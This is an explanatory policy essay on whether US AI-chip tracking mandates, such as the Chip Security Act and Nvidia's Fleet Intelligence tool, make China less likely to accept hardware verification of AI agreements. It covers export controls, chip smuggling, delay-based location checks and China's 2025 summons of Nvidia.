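# Whether US chip tracking mandates make China less likely to accept hardware verification of AI agreements

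## The claim and the background it needs

A tracking mandate legally requires companies that export AI chips to have a way of checking whether the chips have ended up somewhere unauthorized. US lawmakers have proposed one, mainly to stop chips from reaching China without permission. Similar techniques could one day help the United States and China check each other's compliance with an AI agreement. One worry is that Chinese leaders will refuse such checks because they first encountered the techniques as a tool of American containment.

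An AI chip, also called an accelerator, is a processor built for training and running AI models. Training is the computation that turns data into a working model, and a large training run uses thousands of linked chips for weeks or months. The American company Nvidia designs the best-known AI chips, including the H100, the H200 and the weaker H20. Chinese companies design their own accelerators, such as Huawei's Ascend line. Few firms can make the most advanced chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) counts three producers of the high-bandwidth memory the chips need and one maker of the most advanced lithography machines, while one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost all advanced logic chips. A government that wants to influence who builds advanced AI can therefore control chips more easily than code or researchers.

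### Export controls and diversion

An export control requires sellers to get a government licence before sending certain goods abroad. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs these controls, applied them to advanced AI chips bound for China. BIS justified this in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) by saying that China was using such technology to produce advanced military systems, including weapons of mass destruction, to speed up military decisions, and to commit human rights abuses. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes a wider aim of limiting the computing power that companies headquartered in China can get for frontier AI, including for civilian uses. Beijing presumably finds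 this wider aim harder to accept.

The US has both tightened and loosened its chip controls. BIS widened them in October 2023. In April 2025 it extended licensing to the H20, which Nvidia had developed to comply with the earlier limits, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. Washington lifted that restriction in July. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) followed in January. BIS now reviews applications for the H200 and weaker chips case by case and still presumes denial for stronger ones. The exporter must certify, among other things, that shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of what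 it ships to US customers. "Denying China chips" is therefore shorthand for a policy that now allows some sales and withholds the best products.

Diversion means moving an exported chip to a place or user that its export licence does not allow. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told the news site Transformer how this usually happens (*Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*). A shell company or distributor in a third country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, someone relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company disappears. A shipment can range from a handful of chips to 10,000.

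*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology on two features of the chip trade that make smuggling easier. First, factories outside the United States make most of the chips that American companies design, so US officers have little chance to notice or intervene when a shipment is diverted. Second, a chip may pass from designer to server manufacturer to distributor to reseller before it reaches a user, and each sale gives smugglers an opportunity.

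Epoch AI estimates that through the end of 2025, smugglers moved AI chips into China with the combined computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. The range is wide mostly because Epoch AI has to guess what share of smuggling is detected, and it puts that share anywhere from 10% to 80%. In the largest case so far, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a pass-through company that was sending servers on to China.

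BIS looks for diversion using trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips and visits to buyers abroad. Its budget for this work is small, and its technology is out of date. In November 2026, citing diversion risk, it added licence requirements for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but a licence governs where a chip is supposed to go and gives BIS little information about where it is a year later. This has led to interest in location verification, which means any method of confirming where a chip is, from a site visit to a timed electronic signal. In May 2025, members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act, which would mandate chip tracking. That July, the White House's AI Action Plan called for the government to explore location verification. The bill is still not law. In mid-November 2026 it was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for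 the Senate's annual defence authorisation act, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

### Checking an agreement

Verification serves a different purpose in a treaty. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), which was written with the United States and China in mind, uses the term "verification mechanism" for anything that makes one party to an agreement more confident that the other is complying, usually by revealing violations. A state that gives up something valuable wants to know that its rival has given it up too. For this reason, according to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), the political feasibility of an AI agreement can depend on whether the parties can tell who is complying.

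Suppose two states agree that neither will carry out a training run that uses more than a set total amount of computation. Each has to show the other that its chips have stayed under the cap, preferably without revealing what else the chips were doing. In one method that Scher and Thiergart describe, the operator of a data centre keeps a register of every job, and the other side checks it. The operator then shows that the remaining unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

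In a hypothetical example, a data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month, and a training run above the cap needs at least 3 million. If the other state's inspectors conclude that 5 million chip-hours went to permitted work, perhaps by re-running a sample of the declared jobs in a facility that both governments trust, the 2.2 million left unexplained are too few for such a run. But if a second data centre has the same gap, the two together have 4.4 million unexplained chip-hours, which is enough because developers can spread one training run over several sites. A single centre with the same gap two months in a row would also have enough. The accounts therefore have to cover every site and carry over from month to month, and they are of little use if one side has a warehouse of chips that the other doesn't know about.

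Chip location matters for verifying a treaty as well as for customs enforcement. Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into preventing the use of monitored chips to break the rules, steering newly made chips into monitored facilities, and finding hidden chips. Their analysis covers only technical feasibility and leaves out what they call sovereignty frictions, which would include a Chinese objection.

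Hardware verification uses features on or attached to chips to help check compliance with an agreement. A chip might prove its identity and the state of its software with a cryptographic message, a technique called attestation. Scher and Thiergart also discuss a secure processor that would sit beside the chip and save snapshots of the chip's memory, which a verifier could compare with the job the operator had declared. The processor could sit in an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. They stress, though, that inspectors with physical access to data centres can often substitute for hardware that nobody has built yet. The claim about tracking mandates concerns on-chip features, and a government could, at least in principle, refuse those and still accept inspectors.

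Most of the verification hardware is not ready yet. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that the vast majority of the approaches they surveyed needed years of research and development before they could be used. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is only a little more encouraging, describing such approaches as "technically feasible in principle but unevenly mature in practice".

### A check by one state and a check by both

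A timed signal showing that a chip is in Malaysia could serve an export officer or a treaty inspector equally well. Export enforcement and treaty verification may share much of their engineering, but their politics overlap much less.

Under a tracking mandate, the US government alone writes the rule, which covers exported chips. The US uses the results for its own enforcement, and Chinese inspectors get no access to American data centres. A mutual regime is an agreement in which each side opens its chips to checks that the other can trust, using a method both governments negotiate. Each gives up some secrecy in return for information about its rival, so each has a reason to want the checks to work.

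The US already runs its own checks on chips, and these give some idea of the evidence Chinese officials have had to judge by. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes an August 2025 Reuters report that US authorities had secretly placed location trackers in shipments they considered at high risk of diversion to China. The US also inspects buyers openly. Under a policy that BIS announced with the October 2022 controls, if a foreign government's inaction delays an inspection of a buyer for 60 days, BIS puts the buyer on a list of unverified companies. After a second 60-day process, BIS can move the buyer to the Entity List, which restricts its access to US technology.

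Some cases fall in between. A Chinese company that wants H200s under the January 2026 rule has to screen its own remote users, and it may be willing to. But the company would be accepting terms of sale, without its government agreeing to anything or learning anything about American chips.

The two kinds of check can also differ in how much they reveal. Much of export enforcement can rely on knowing where a chip is, whereas verifying a cap on training runs requires some knowledge of what the chip is doing. Ammann argues in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* that sophisticated hardware mechanisms could potentially verify use as well as location, and perhaps prevent violations of multilateral agreements. A government that dislikes having its chips located seems to have more reason to dislike having their work examined. The claim depends partly on whether getting the same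 view of the other side's chips would make up for that.

### The claim in four steps

Laid out as a causal chain, the claim is this:

1. The US mandates tracking of exported AI chips in order to deny China chips.
2. Chinese officials read on-chip features of this kind as surveillance or outside control.
3. They turn Chinese buyers away from the chips and take a public position against such features.
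4. That position later blocks hardware verification that China would otherwise have accepted.

The sponsors of the proposed US mandate state their motive. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a proposed replacement text for the bill, lists diversion among its findings, "particularly diversion to the People's Republic of China". But Congress has not yet passed a mandate, so any Chinese reaction so far is to a proposal, to the trackers and inspections already in use, or to the export controls in general, and it will often be hard to tell which.

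The claim can hold even if Chinese officials are wrong about the technology. They usually fear a backdoor, a hidden function that lets an outsider read from or control a device, or remote shutdown, which lets an outsider disable a chip from a distance. Transformer points out that a location check based on signal timing needs neither. But it matters more whether officials believe what they say. In 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet and data-security regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20. If the officials behind such a step are really afraid, the fear may last into treaty negotiations, but if they mainly want to help Huawei sell chips, they can drop the objection when it stops being useful.

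American industry lobbyists already make part of this argument. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, which presents the case of ITI, a technology trade association, warns that a mandate would create an impression of deepening US government control and push foreign customers towards alternatives. ITI's members sell these products, so the warning serves their interests, though that doesn't make it wrong. But it concerns lost customers and doesn't address treaties, so the claim still needs an explanation of how the reaction to a mandate now would hinder an agreement later.

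The mandates could plausibly make China less likely to accept hardware verification in two ways. First, officials who have told the public that on-chip features are a threat would find it embarrassing to accept them, even on equal terms. Second, if Chinese companies move to domestic accelerators, a feature built into Nvidia's products would reveal little about what China is training, and an agreement would need Chinese designers to build an equivalent that Americans could trust. A change of leadership or mood in Beijing could remove the political obstacle fairly quickly, but it would not change which chips are already in the data centres.

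The last step in the chain, unlike the others, is a counterfactual. It compares the world in which the US pursues tracking mandates with one in which it does not, and nobody can observe the second. If *p* is the chance that China would accept hardware verification without the mandates, and *q* is the chance with them, the claim is that *q* is lower than *p*. Chinese anger at the mandates does not prove this. China might have refused anyway, out of military secrecy or because it was behind and did not want a cap, in which case *p* was already close to zero and the mandates could hardly reduce it. If *p* was 10%, they cannot have lowered the chance by more than ten percentage points. Or China might object loudly now and still sign later because by then it wants the United States held to the same limits, in which case *q* would be about as high as *p*.

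The chip controls date from October 2022, more than two years before the Chip Security Act. Without tracking mandates, Washington would most likely still withhold its best chips from China, and Chinese officials would still have that reason to distrust American proposals about hardware. The mandates are therefore responsible only for any distrust they add to what the controls had already caused.

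The opposing argument is that someone must build a verification mechanism and show that it works before any mutual regime is possible, and that export enforcement offers a chance to do this, as Avellar suggests in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. If so, a tracking mandate could bring an agreement closer even while Beijing objects to the mandate.

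## What the US rules require and how a location check works

The Chip Security Act might not require any change to the chips themselves. Its recent versions would let the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, accept site visits or a certified inventory instead of an electronic signal, and they do not direct officials to require new hardware. The original version, from May 2025, was less specific about methods and more ambitious about possible later measures. It was still the latest version when Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia that summer.

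### How the bill changed

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 15 May 2025. A House redline dated 15 July 2025 combines the original wording with a proposed replacement. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a third text by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, as Huizenga's office announced in *UNANIMOUS*. Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), a blogger's critique, quotes the main clauses of that text. In June Huizenga offered a fourth version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), to attach the measure to the annual defence bill.

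| | May 2025 | July 2025 draft | March 2026 | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the mechanism must verify | The chip's location | The chip's location | Whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern" | As in March |
| Which mechanisms qualify | Any software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanism | Site audits, certified inventories, timed signals, or others that Commerce approves | About four options, including site audits and timed signals | As in July, with more firms able to certify |
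| Deadline after enactment | 180 days | One year | One year | One year, with a study due at 210 days and a proposed rule at 270 |
| What companies must report | Credible information about a wrong location, a wrong user or tampering | As in May | Any failure to confirm that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern | Commerce may require the March report |
| Study of further features | Due after one year; Commerce must then require those it finds appropriate | Due after two years; Commerce must then require them | Due after two years; Commerce may then require them | As in March |

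The July draft allowed several ways to comply without modifying the chip. An auditor could visit the buyer's approved site and count the chips. An American cloud company with its own data centre in Malaysia could certify that all its chips were still there, if it kept continuous control of them. The June version extends this option to any company that Commerce considers reliable. Rehman objects that the March text calls for "periodic" audits but does not require them to be random or at short notice, so an operator could hide any violations before the auditor arrived. That objection seems right, although Commerce could fix the problem when it writes the detailed rule.

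The change from "location" to "illegally diverted" affects how precise a location check must be. Under the 2025 texts, a licence holder who learned that a chip had moved from one Malaysian data centre to another would have had to report it. The later texts concentrate on whether the chip has reached a destination of concern, which the June version defines as a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country that Commerce names. It is much easier to tell from a rough location whether a chip has reached such a country than whether it has moved between data centres.

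The reporting rule, by contrast, became stricter until June. Under the earlier wording, a company had to pass on "credible information", but a chip's failure to respond did not clearly qualify. The March text requires a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, after allowing reasonable time for repairs, so a chip that stopped responding would have to be reported. Because a smuggler's easiest option is to keep the chip from responding, this is probably the most useful requirement in the bill, but the June version makes it optional.

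### The features Congress asked officials to study

The original bill told Commerce to examine two things that go well beyond location. One was "workload verification", meaning ways of checking what computation a chip is running. The other was ways "to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. If a chip's maker can change how it functions after a theft, an outsider can effectively disable it. The bill also let Commerce consider other mechanisms to serve any national security or foreign policy objective it thought appropriate.

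Both items were gone by June 2026, and the July 2025 draft already seems to omit them. The remaining study covers ways to prevent tampering and any other method that Commerce thinks could stop unauthorized use. That last category is broad enough for an official to include workload verification again. The 2025 texts required Commerce to mandate whatever features it found appropriate within two years of finishing the study, but the 2026 texts make this optional. Rehman calculates that improved mechanisms might not become mandatory until about four years after enactment.

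The July draft also states that nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside a permitted area.) Nor does the Act direct Commerce to require location verification built into hardware. The June version keeps both provisions in slightly different words. American supporters can fairly cite them against the charge that Congress wants to install off switches. But the provisions only say that the Act does not direct Commerce to require these features, which is weaker than a ban. Commerce would keep its other export-control powers, which the June version expressly preserves, and a suspicious reader in Beijing could accurately point that out.

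### Who holds the data, and why Congress wants it

Each version of the bill allows the Commerce Department to keep a record of every exported chip's location and current user, but none requires it to. The 2025 texts let the department demand the necessary information from licence holders. The June amendment lets it ask anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing the chips. Rehman wants the record to be mandatory, partly because it could later help verify a treaty.

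Neither the July draft nor the June amendment gives the receiving country's government a right to see any of this. The June text directs Commerce to work out how to apply the rules flexibly in countries with data-localization or privacy laws, which might make them easier to apply in Europe or Southeast Asia. It also exempts chips inside the United States from all the requirements.

The bill's stated purpose is partly commercial. The findings in the July draft state that exported chips "must be protected from diversion, theft, and other unauthorized use or exploitation", and that better detection could allow more flexible controls and larger shipments to partner countries. Brian Mast, whose committee passed the bill, was blunter, saying "This is about winning the AI Arms Race" in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). A further section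 in the June version orders the Pentagon to report each year on how China's Rocket Force, which operates the country's missiles, uses AI and American chip technology.

### Chips sold lawfully to China

On its face, the bill covers chips that Chinese companies buy with a US licence. The June text applies to "any covered integrated circuit product" that is exported to a foreign country, re-exported, or transferred within a foreign country, and it contains no exemption for licensed sales. The covered categories include 3A090, the export classification for advanced data-centre chips such as the H200.

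It is less clear what a mechanism on such a chip would have to show. An H200 that a company in Shenzhen bought with a licence is legally in a destination of concern, so a timed signal placing it in southern China would reveal nothing improper. The remaining risk is that the buyer passes the chip to someone else, perhaps a military laboratory in the same city, and a location check accurate to tens of kilometres would miss that. To get much value from covering these chips, Commerce would need to count them on site or learn who was using them, and both are more intrusive than a signal. The June version lets Commerce vary the mechanism by region and by company, so it could instead decide to require very little.

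The group may be almost empty for now. Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The bill would therefore directly affect mainly data centres in places like Malaysia, and would affect Chinese companies mostly by reducing the supply of smuggled chips.

### Where the bill stands

Huizenga had tried once before to amend the annual defence bill, with a discussion draft in August 2025 for the previous year's bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*). The defence bill is attractive for this purpose because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. The House passed its version of the current bill on 22 July 2026 (Ripon Advance, *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026).

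Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal, citing Bloomberg, says Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. House and Senate leaders had already agreed that the defense bill would include the Chip Security Act and two other bills, one of which would bar sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months.

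The final text of the package was not yet available on 4 December. According to Faisal's summary, the Act requires "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which is consistent with both 2026 versions. The summary does not specify whether reporting chips that do not respond will be compulsory, as in the March version, or optional, as in the June version. If the Act becomes law this month with a one-year deadline, the basic requirement would apply by December 2027.

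### A delay-based check, step by step

The electronic method the bill names is "ping-based location verification", a delay-based check that relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light.

1. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge and starts a clock. The challenge is a fresh random number, so nobody can prepare the answer in advance.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back.
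3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature. A valid one shows that this particular chip replied, and that it did so after the challenge went out.
4. The server converts the elapsed time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

If the round trip takes time *t* and the signal moves at speed *v*, the greatest possible distance is *d* = *vt*/2. The formula divides by two because the signal travels out and back.

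Suppose the landmark is in Singapore and the chip's reply arrives after 8 milliseconds, or 4 milliseconds each way. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so the chip is within about 800 km. A cautious verifier would use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, because part of the route might run over radio links, which are faster than fibre. That raises the limit to about 1,200 km. The large Chinese island of Hainan is almost 2,000 km from Singapore and the Chinese mainland is further away, so the chip can't be in either place.

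The check can rule out distant locations, but it gives much less information about where the chip actually is. Kuala Lumpur is about 300 km from Singapore and satisfies both limits. Jakarta, at roughly 900 km, is outside the fibre limit but inside the vacuum limit. Real cables also bend, routers add delay, and the chip needs some time to compute its signature. If signing takes 2 milliseconds, only 6 are left for travel, and the true limit in fibre is 600 km. A verifier who doesn't know the signing time can ignore it and still get a valid upper limit on the distance, since every such delay makes the chip look further away than it is. Adding more landmarks narrows the possible area, because the chip must lie within the permitted distance of each one.

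A slow reply is weak evidence that a chip is in China. A signal in fibre can travel to a point 4,000 km away and back in 40 milliseconds, so a chip that takes that long to answer a server in Singapore could be in Shanghai. It could also be just across the strait in Malaysia, on a congested network. A fast reply can rule out China, but a slow one leaves the location unconfirmed, and somebody then has to find out why.

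Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology as saying that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best. A round trip over that distance through fibre takes about a third of a millisecond. Parts of Malaysia are less than 20 miles from the middle of Singapore, so even a very good check could put a chip in the wrong country. This would be a serious defect if Commerce wanted to hold each chip to the address on its licence, but it hardly matters for telling whether a chip has gone to China, which is roughly the question in the 2026 wording of the bill.

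There is little public evidence of how well location checks perform. Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version has worked on Nvidia's H100, but they give no error rate or distances. Drawing on earlier work by Brass and Aarne, they put the cost of developing the firmware (the low-level software that runs on the chip) at under $1 million, and the cost of a network of landmark servers at between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. Under their plan, the chip makers would run that network, and BIS would periodically ask exporters or users to start a check. An American company would therefore receive the timings before the US government did.

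The method cannot locate chips in transit, which is a large gap. A chip in a crate has no power or network connection, so it cannot answer a challenge, and the check would not detect a smuggler diverting the shipment. The diversion would show up only later, when the chip failed to report from the data centre where its buyer had promised to install it, and only if someone had kept a register of where each chip belonged. Determined operators can also try to distort the measured delays or compromise a landmark server. To counter these problems, Avellar and Grunewald suggest a central register and more servers near high-risk countries, and they describe the method as a way of making evasion more expensive. They still rate its likely effectiveness as high, and would use it as a first line of detection, with inspectors following up anything odd.

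### Checks that need no signal

Physical inspections can also be fooled. In the Supermicro smuggling case, prosecutors allege that the defendants set up non-working replicas of servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, in place of machines they had already shipped to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should test whether equipment works and look for tampered labels. They add that a cryptographic reply from a powered-on chip would be stronger proof than a serial number, which is a reason to combine visits with attestation.

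They also propose a check by post, in which BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. An owner whose chip was in China would struggle to get it to an embassy in Kuala Lumpur in that time. Occasional requests would add little work, because data centres already take chips out of service. A study of 1,056 high-end Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre found that operators replaced about 0.45% of them a year. The owner would lose the chip for a few days unless BIS lent a spare, and embassies would need secure storage and trained staff.

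The bill's open-ended category, "other mechanisms", could probably include such returns. They add nothing to the chip, so nobody could plausibly call them a backdoor. A US government worried mainly about foreign suspicion of on-chip features could enforce much of the Act this way, though this would take more labour.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025, while Congress was still debating a mandate, Nvidia announced that it was developing monitoring software that customers could choose to install in their data centres. The announcement covered temperature, power use and failing parts, but did not advertise a way to locate chips. Nvidia also said in the announcement that its chips have no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. Citing Reuters, Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* that the software could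 estimate a chip's location and that Nvidia had demonstrated this only privately.

The company released the product, Fleet Intelligence, for general use in May 2026. The customer installs a small program, or agent, on each server. Nvidia says the agent sends data on power, temperature, utilisation, memory bandwidth, errors and the health of the connections between chips to a cloud service that Nvidia manages. The agent also checks drivers, firmware and settings for consistency. For attestation, the chip measures its own state and signs the measurements with a certificate held on the device. An Nvidia server compares them with the values that a genuine, unmodified chip should give, and the customer sees a pass or a fail, daily or on demand.

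林 (2026) also reports, in the Taiwanese news article *輝達防走私新武器 10萬顆GPU可驗位置*, that the system estimates location from communication delay and other parameters, not from a GPS receiver in the chip, and that it has no remote shutdown function. Nvidia's documentation supports the claim about shutdown, since it describes the agent as read-only and unable to change the configuration of the machine it runs on. Customers can check this in the agent's source code, which Nvidia has published. But that code doesn't show what the chip's firmware can do, and Nvidia keeps most of the firmware private, so publishing the agent's code would not reassure someone who already believes the chip has a hidden function.

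Accounts differ on who ends up with the data. The Taiwanese report cites TechCrunch as saying that the tool does not itself send data directly to Nvidia, and that it is meant to let customers submit identity and location records in a form an auditor can verify. But the same report and Nvidia's documentation both describe the agent sending its readings to a service that Nvidia hosts. Both descriptions may be right if the customer controls who can view the account. The distinction probably matters little to a foreign government, because an American company runs the servers and the US government can audit the results.

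Participation became steadily less voluntary. In early November 2026, Nvidia began requiring Southeast Asian cloud companies to join the monitoring programme if they wanted official partner status, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November, it announced that it would require all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. It has given no start date, according to Voltgrid News. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool was already monitoring more than 100,000 data-centre chips by the time of the announcement. Nvidia will also continue to inspect customers' sites.

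Those 100,000 chips are a poor sample for judging whether the tool catches smugglers, because until this autumn most of their owners had installed it by choice, and a company with diverted chips would not have. The new rule reaches less willing customers, but it still depends on Nvidia knowing who they are. A shell company that disappears after taking delivery won't be running the agent. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators on 3 December that no single company could stop smuggling. Some honest resellers will probably welcome the tool. An executive at International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would gladly adopt it if that helped customers get licences.

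Fleet Intelligence supports attestation only on the Blackwell and newer Vera Rubin generations. The H100, H200 and H20, which are at the centre of the China dispute, belong to the older Hopper generation, so the service can monitor their health but cannot cryptographically confirm their identity. The limit appears to be in the product rather than the chips, since the prototype that Avellar and Grunewald mention ran on an H100.

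### The dispute over feasibility

An industry association has told lawmakers that chip tracking is "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist, says Nvidia privately told him it could be done. Newsroom America reported both claims in November 2026. Foster's account of a private conversation is weak evidence on its own. Two weeks later, however, Nvidia announced that it would require a class of foreign customers to use a location-checking tool. It would be unlikely to do that if it believed the basic idea was infeasible.

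The association may have had in mind a more demanding system, such as a check that pinpoints every chip, resists a well-funded opponent and works on older products. Building one is a research problem, and 180 days would have been a very short time to solve it. But the bill has never clearly required such a system. Even the first version required only techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" on the day of enactment, and since July 2025 the drafts have let companies use audits and inventories, which already exist. Under the June version, Commerce could also waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and the department's other export-control powers had not dealt with the problem of unregulated foreign chips.

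Rehman assumes that the deadlines grew longer between the first and third versions because of chip industry lobbying, which is plausible, but Rehman offers no direct evidence. If a chip's owner cooperates, a location check can already help confirm that the chip is somewhere near Singapore and not in China. Public evidence on checks against an owner who wants to deceive the verifier is limited to a rudimentary prototype, some cost estimates and a commercial service that its maker has only just begun to impose on unwilling customers.

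## What Chinese regulators and state media objected to

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) announced that it had summoned Nvidia over the H20 chip, and it gave the US tracking proposal as one of its reasons. The CAC treated chip tracking as ready, although there is still little public evidence that it works. Of all the Chinese reactions, this one most strongly supports the claim that tracking mandates make China less likely to accept hardware verification, because a government agency tied its complaint to tracking and not just to export controls in general.

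### The summons of 31 July 2025

The CAC's short statement, as translated in the newsletter Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), said that serious security problems in Nvidia's chips had recently been exposed. It also said that US lawmakers had called for exported advanced chips to carry "tracking and location" features, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and "remote shutdown" technologies were already mature. Citing three laws, the CAC required Nvidia to explain the risks of vulnerabilities and backdoors in the H20 and to submit supporting material. It named no bill, lawmaker or expert, and did not claim to have tested a chip.

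The CAC's wording does not make clear whether it thought it had found a backdoor. Geopolitechs translates the key phrase as risks "from vulnerabilities and backdoors in" the H20, which suggests that they exist. Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible 'Security Risks' of Exported H20 Chips* (2025) has the more cautious "backdoor security risks associated with" the chip. The Chinese phrase, 漏洞后门安全风险, is a string of nouns (roughly "vulnerability-backdoor security risks") and allows both readings. The business magazine Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025) went further than either translation, summarising the CAC as alleging a vulnerability that came from tracking and shutdown technologies built into the H20.

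The three laws were the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. Each lets officials who find a significant risk summon the company responsible and require it to fix the problem. These provisions cover network operators, organisations that process data and companies that handle personal information. A chip seller fits none of these categories well, so the CAC seems to have used data law to ask about hardware.

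A summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law, and the possible fines were trivial for Nvidia. According to Geopolitechs, a company that refuses to fix a security defect can be fined at most 500,000 yuan (about $70,000). Nvidia had just ordered 300,000 H20 chips worth about $3.6 billion, according to Asia Times.

When the CAC summoned Nvidia, it had not opened a formal cybersecurity review of the company, which would have been far more serious. It had opened one of the American memory-chip maker Micron on 31 March 2023 and announced on 21 May that Micron had failed. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's products, and other Chinese companies became wary of buying them.

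The timing allows several explanations. The White House had published its AI Action Plan, which called for exploring location verification, the week before. But Washington had allowed H20 sales to resume about two weeks earlier, and US officials had then said publicly that the chip was far from Nvidia's best and that selling it would hold back Huawei. Geopolitechs reports that Chinese scepticism about the H20 rose sharply after those remarks. The chip had been on sale in China since late 2023, and the CAC had apparently not raised the issue publicly before.

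Official warnings about foreign chips began before the summons. On 21 July the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, warned on WeChat that some foreign chips, devices and software might contain deliberate backdoors. The ministry said manufacturers could use these to switch on cameras and microphones or collect data, and that people in sensitive posts could avoid the risk by using Chinese chips and operating systems. The passages that Geopolitechs translates do not mention US tracking proposals. Chinese security officials therefore had a broader fear of foreign hardware, which the tracking proposals did not create but may have made worse.

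Chen (2025), in *For Nvidia*, an analysis first prepared for clients of the consultancy The Asia Group, read the summons mainly as a political signal to a domestic audience. But Chen also reported that sources close to the CAC were worried that the United States might one day threaten China by disabling Nvidia chips remotely, and that the agency wanted to warn Nvidia and other American chip firms. This account is second-hand and its sources are anonymous, but if it is right, a denial that today's H20 has a backdoor would not have settled the matter, because the officials were worried about what Congress might require next.

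### The unnamed American experts

Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the Chip Security Act, is plausibly one of the experts the CAC mentioned. When the bill came out in May 2025, he said that "we have the technical tools" to keep powerful AI technology out of the wrong hands (Tang 2025, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*). *Nvidia Says Its Chips Have No Backdoor Security Risks Amid Chinese Concerns* (Qian 2025) links the CAC's concern to a Reuters report of 5 May about a congressman's plan for mandatory tracking. According to Chinese press accounts, Foster had also discussed remotely preventing unlicensed chips from starting up. The CAC mentioned lawmakers and experts separately, but Foster could fit both descriptions, since he had called himself "Congress's chip designer, AI programmer and PhD physicist".

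The other candidate is a report on "on-chip governance" by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Ten days after the summons, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, discussed both Foster and this report by name in *How the United States Installs 'Backdoors' in Chips* (2025). The post cited the CNAS report as finding that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already have many of the functions needed for on-chip governance, although some were not switched on. That is close to the CAC's claim about maturity. The post is the closest there is to an official identification, but its author may have looked for sources after the CAC had spoken.

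Neither source quite supports the CAC. A chip can have the parts for a location check even if nobody has built a working system from them. Americans disagreed at the time about whether chips could be tracked, and the CAC had taken one side. Jensen Huang had said in May that finding AI chips after their sale was impossible, and Joseph Hoefer, a Washington lobbyist who works on AI, told Asia Times that real-time tracking was "simply not feasible at scale", though both had reasons to oppose a mandate.

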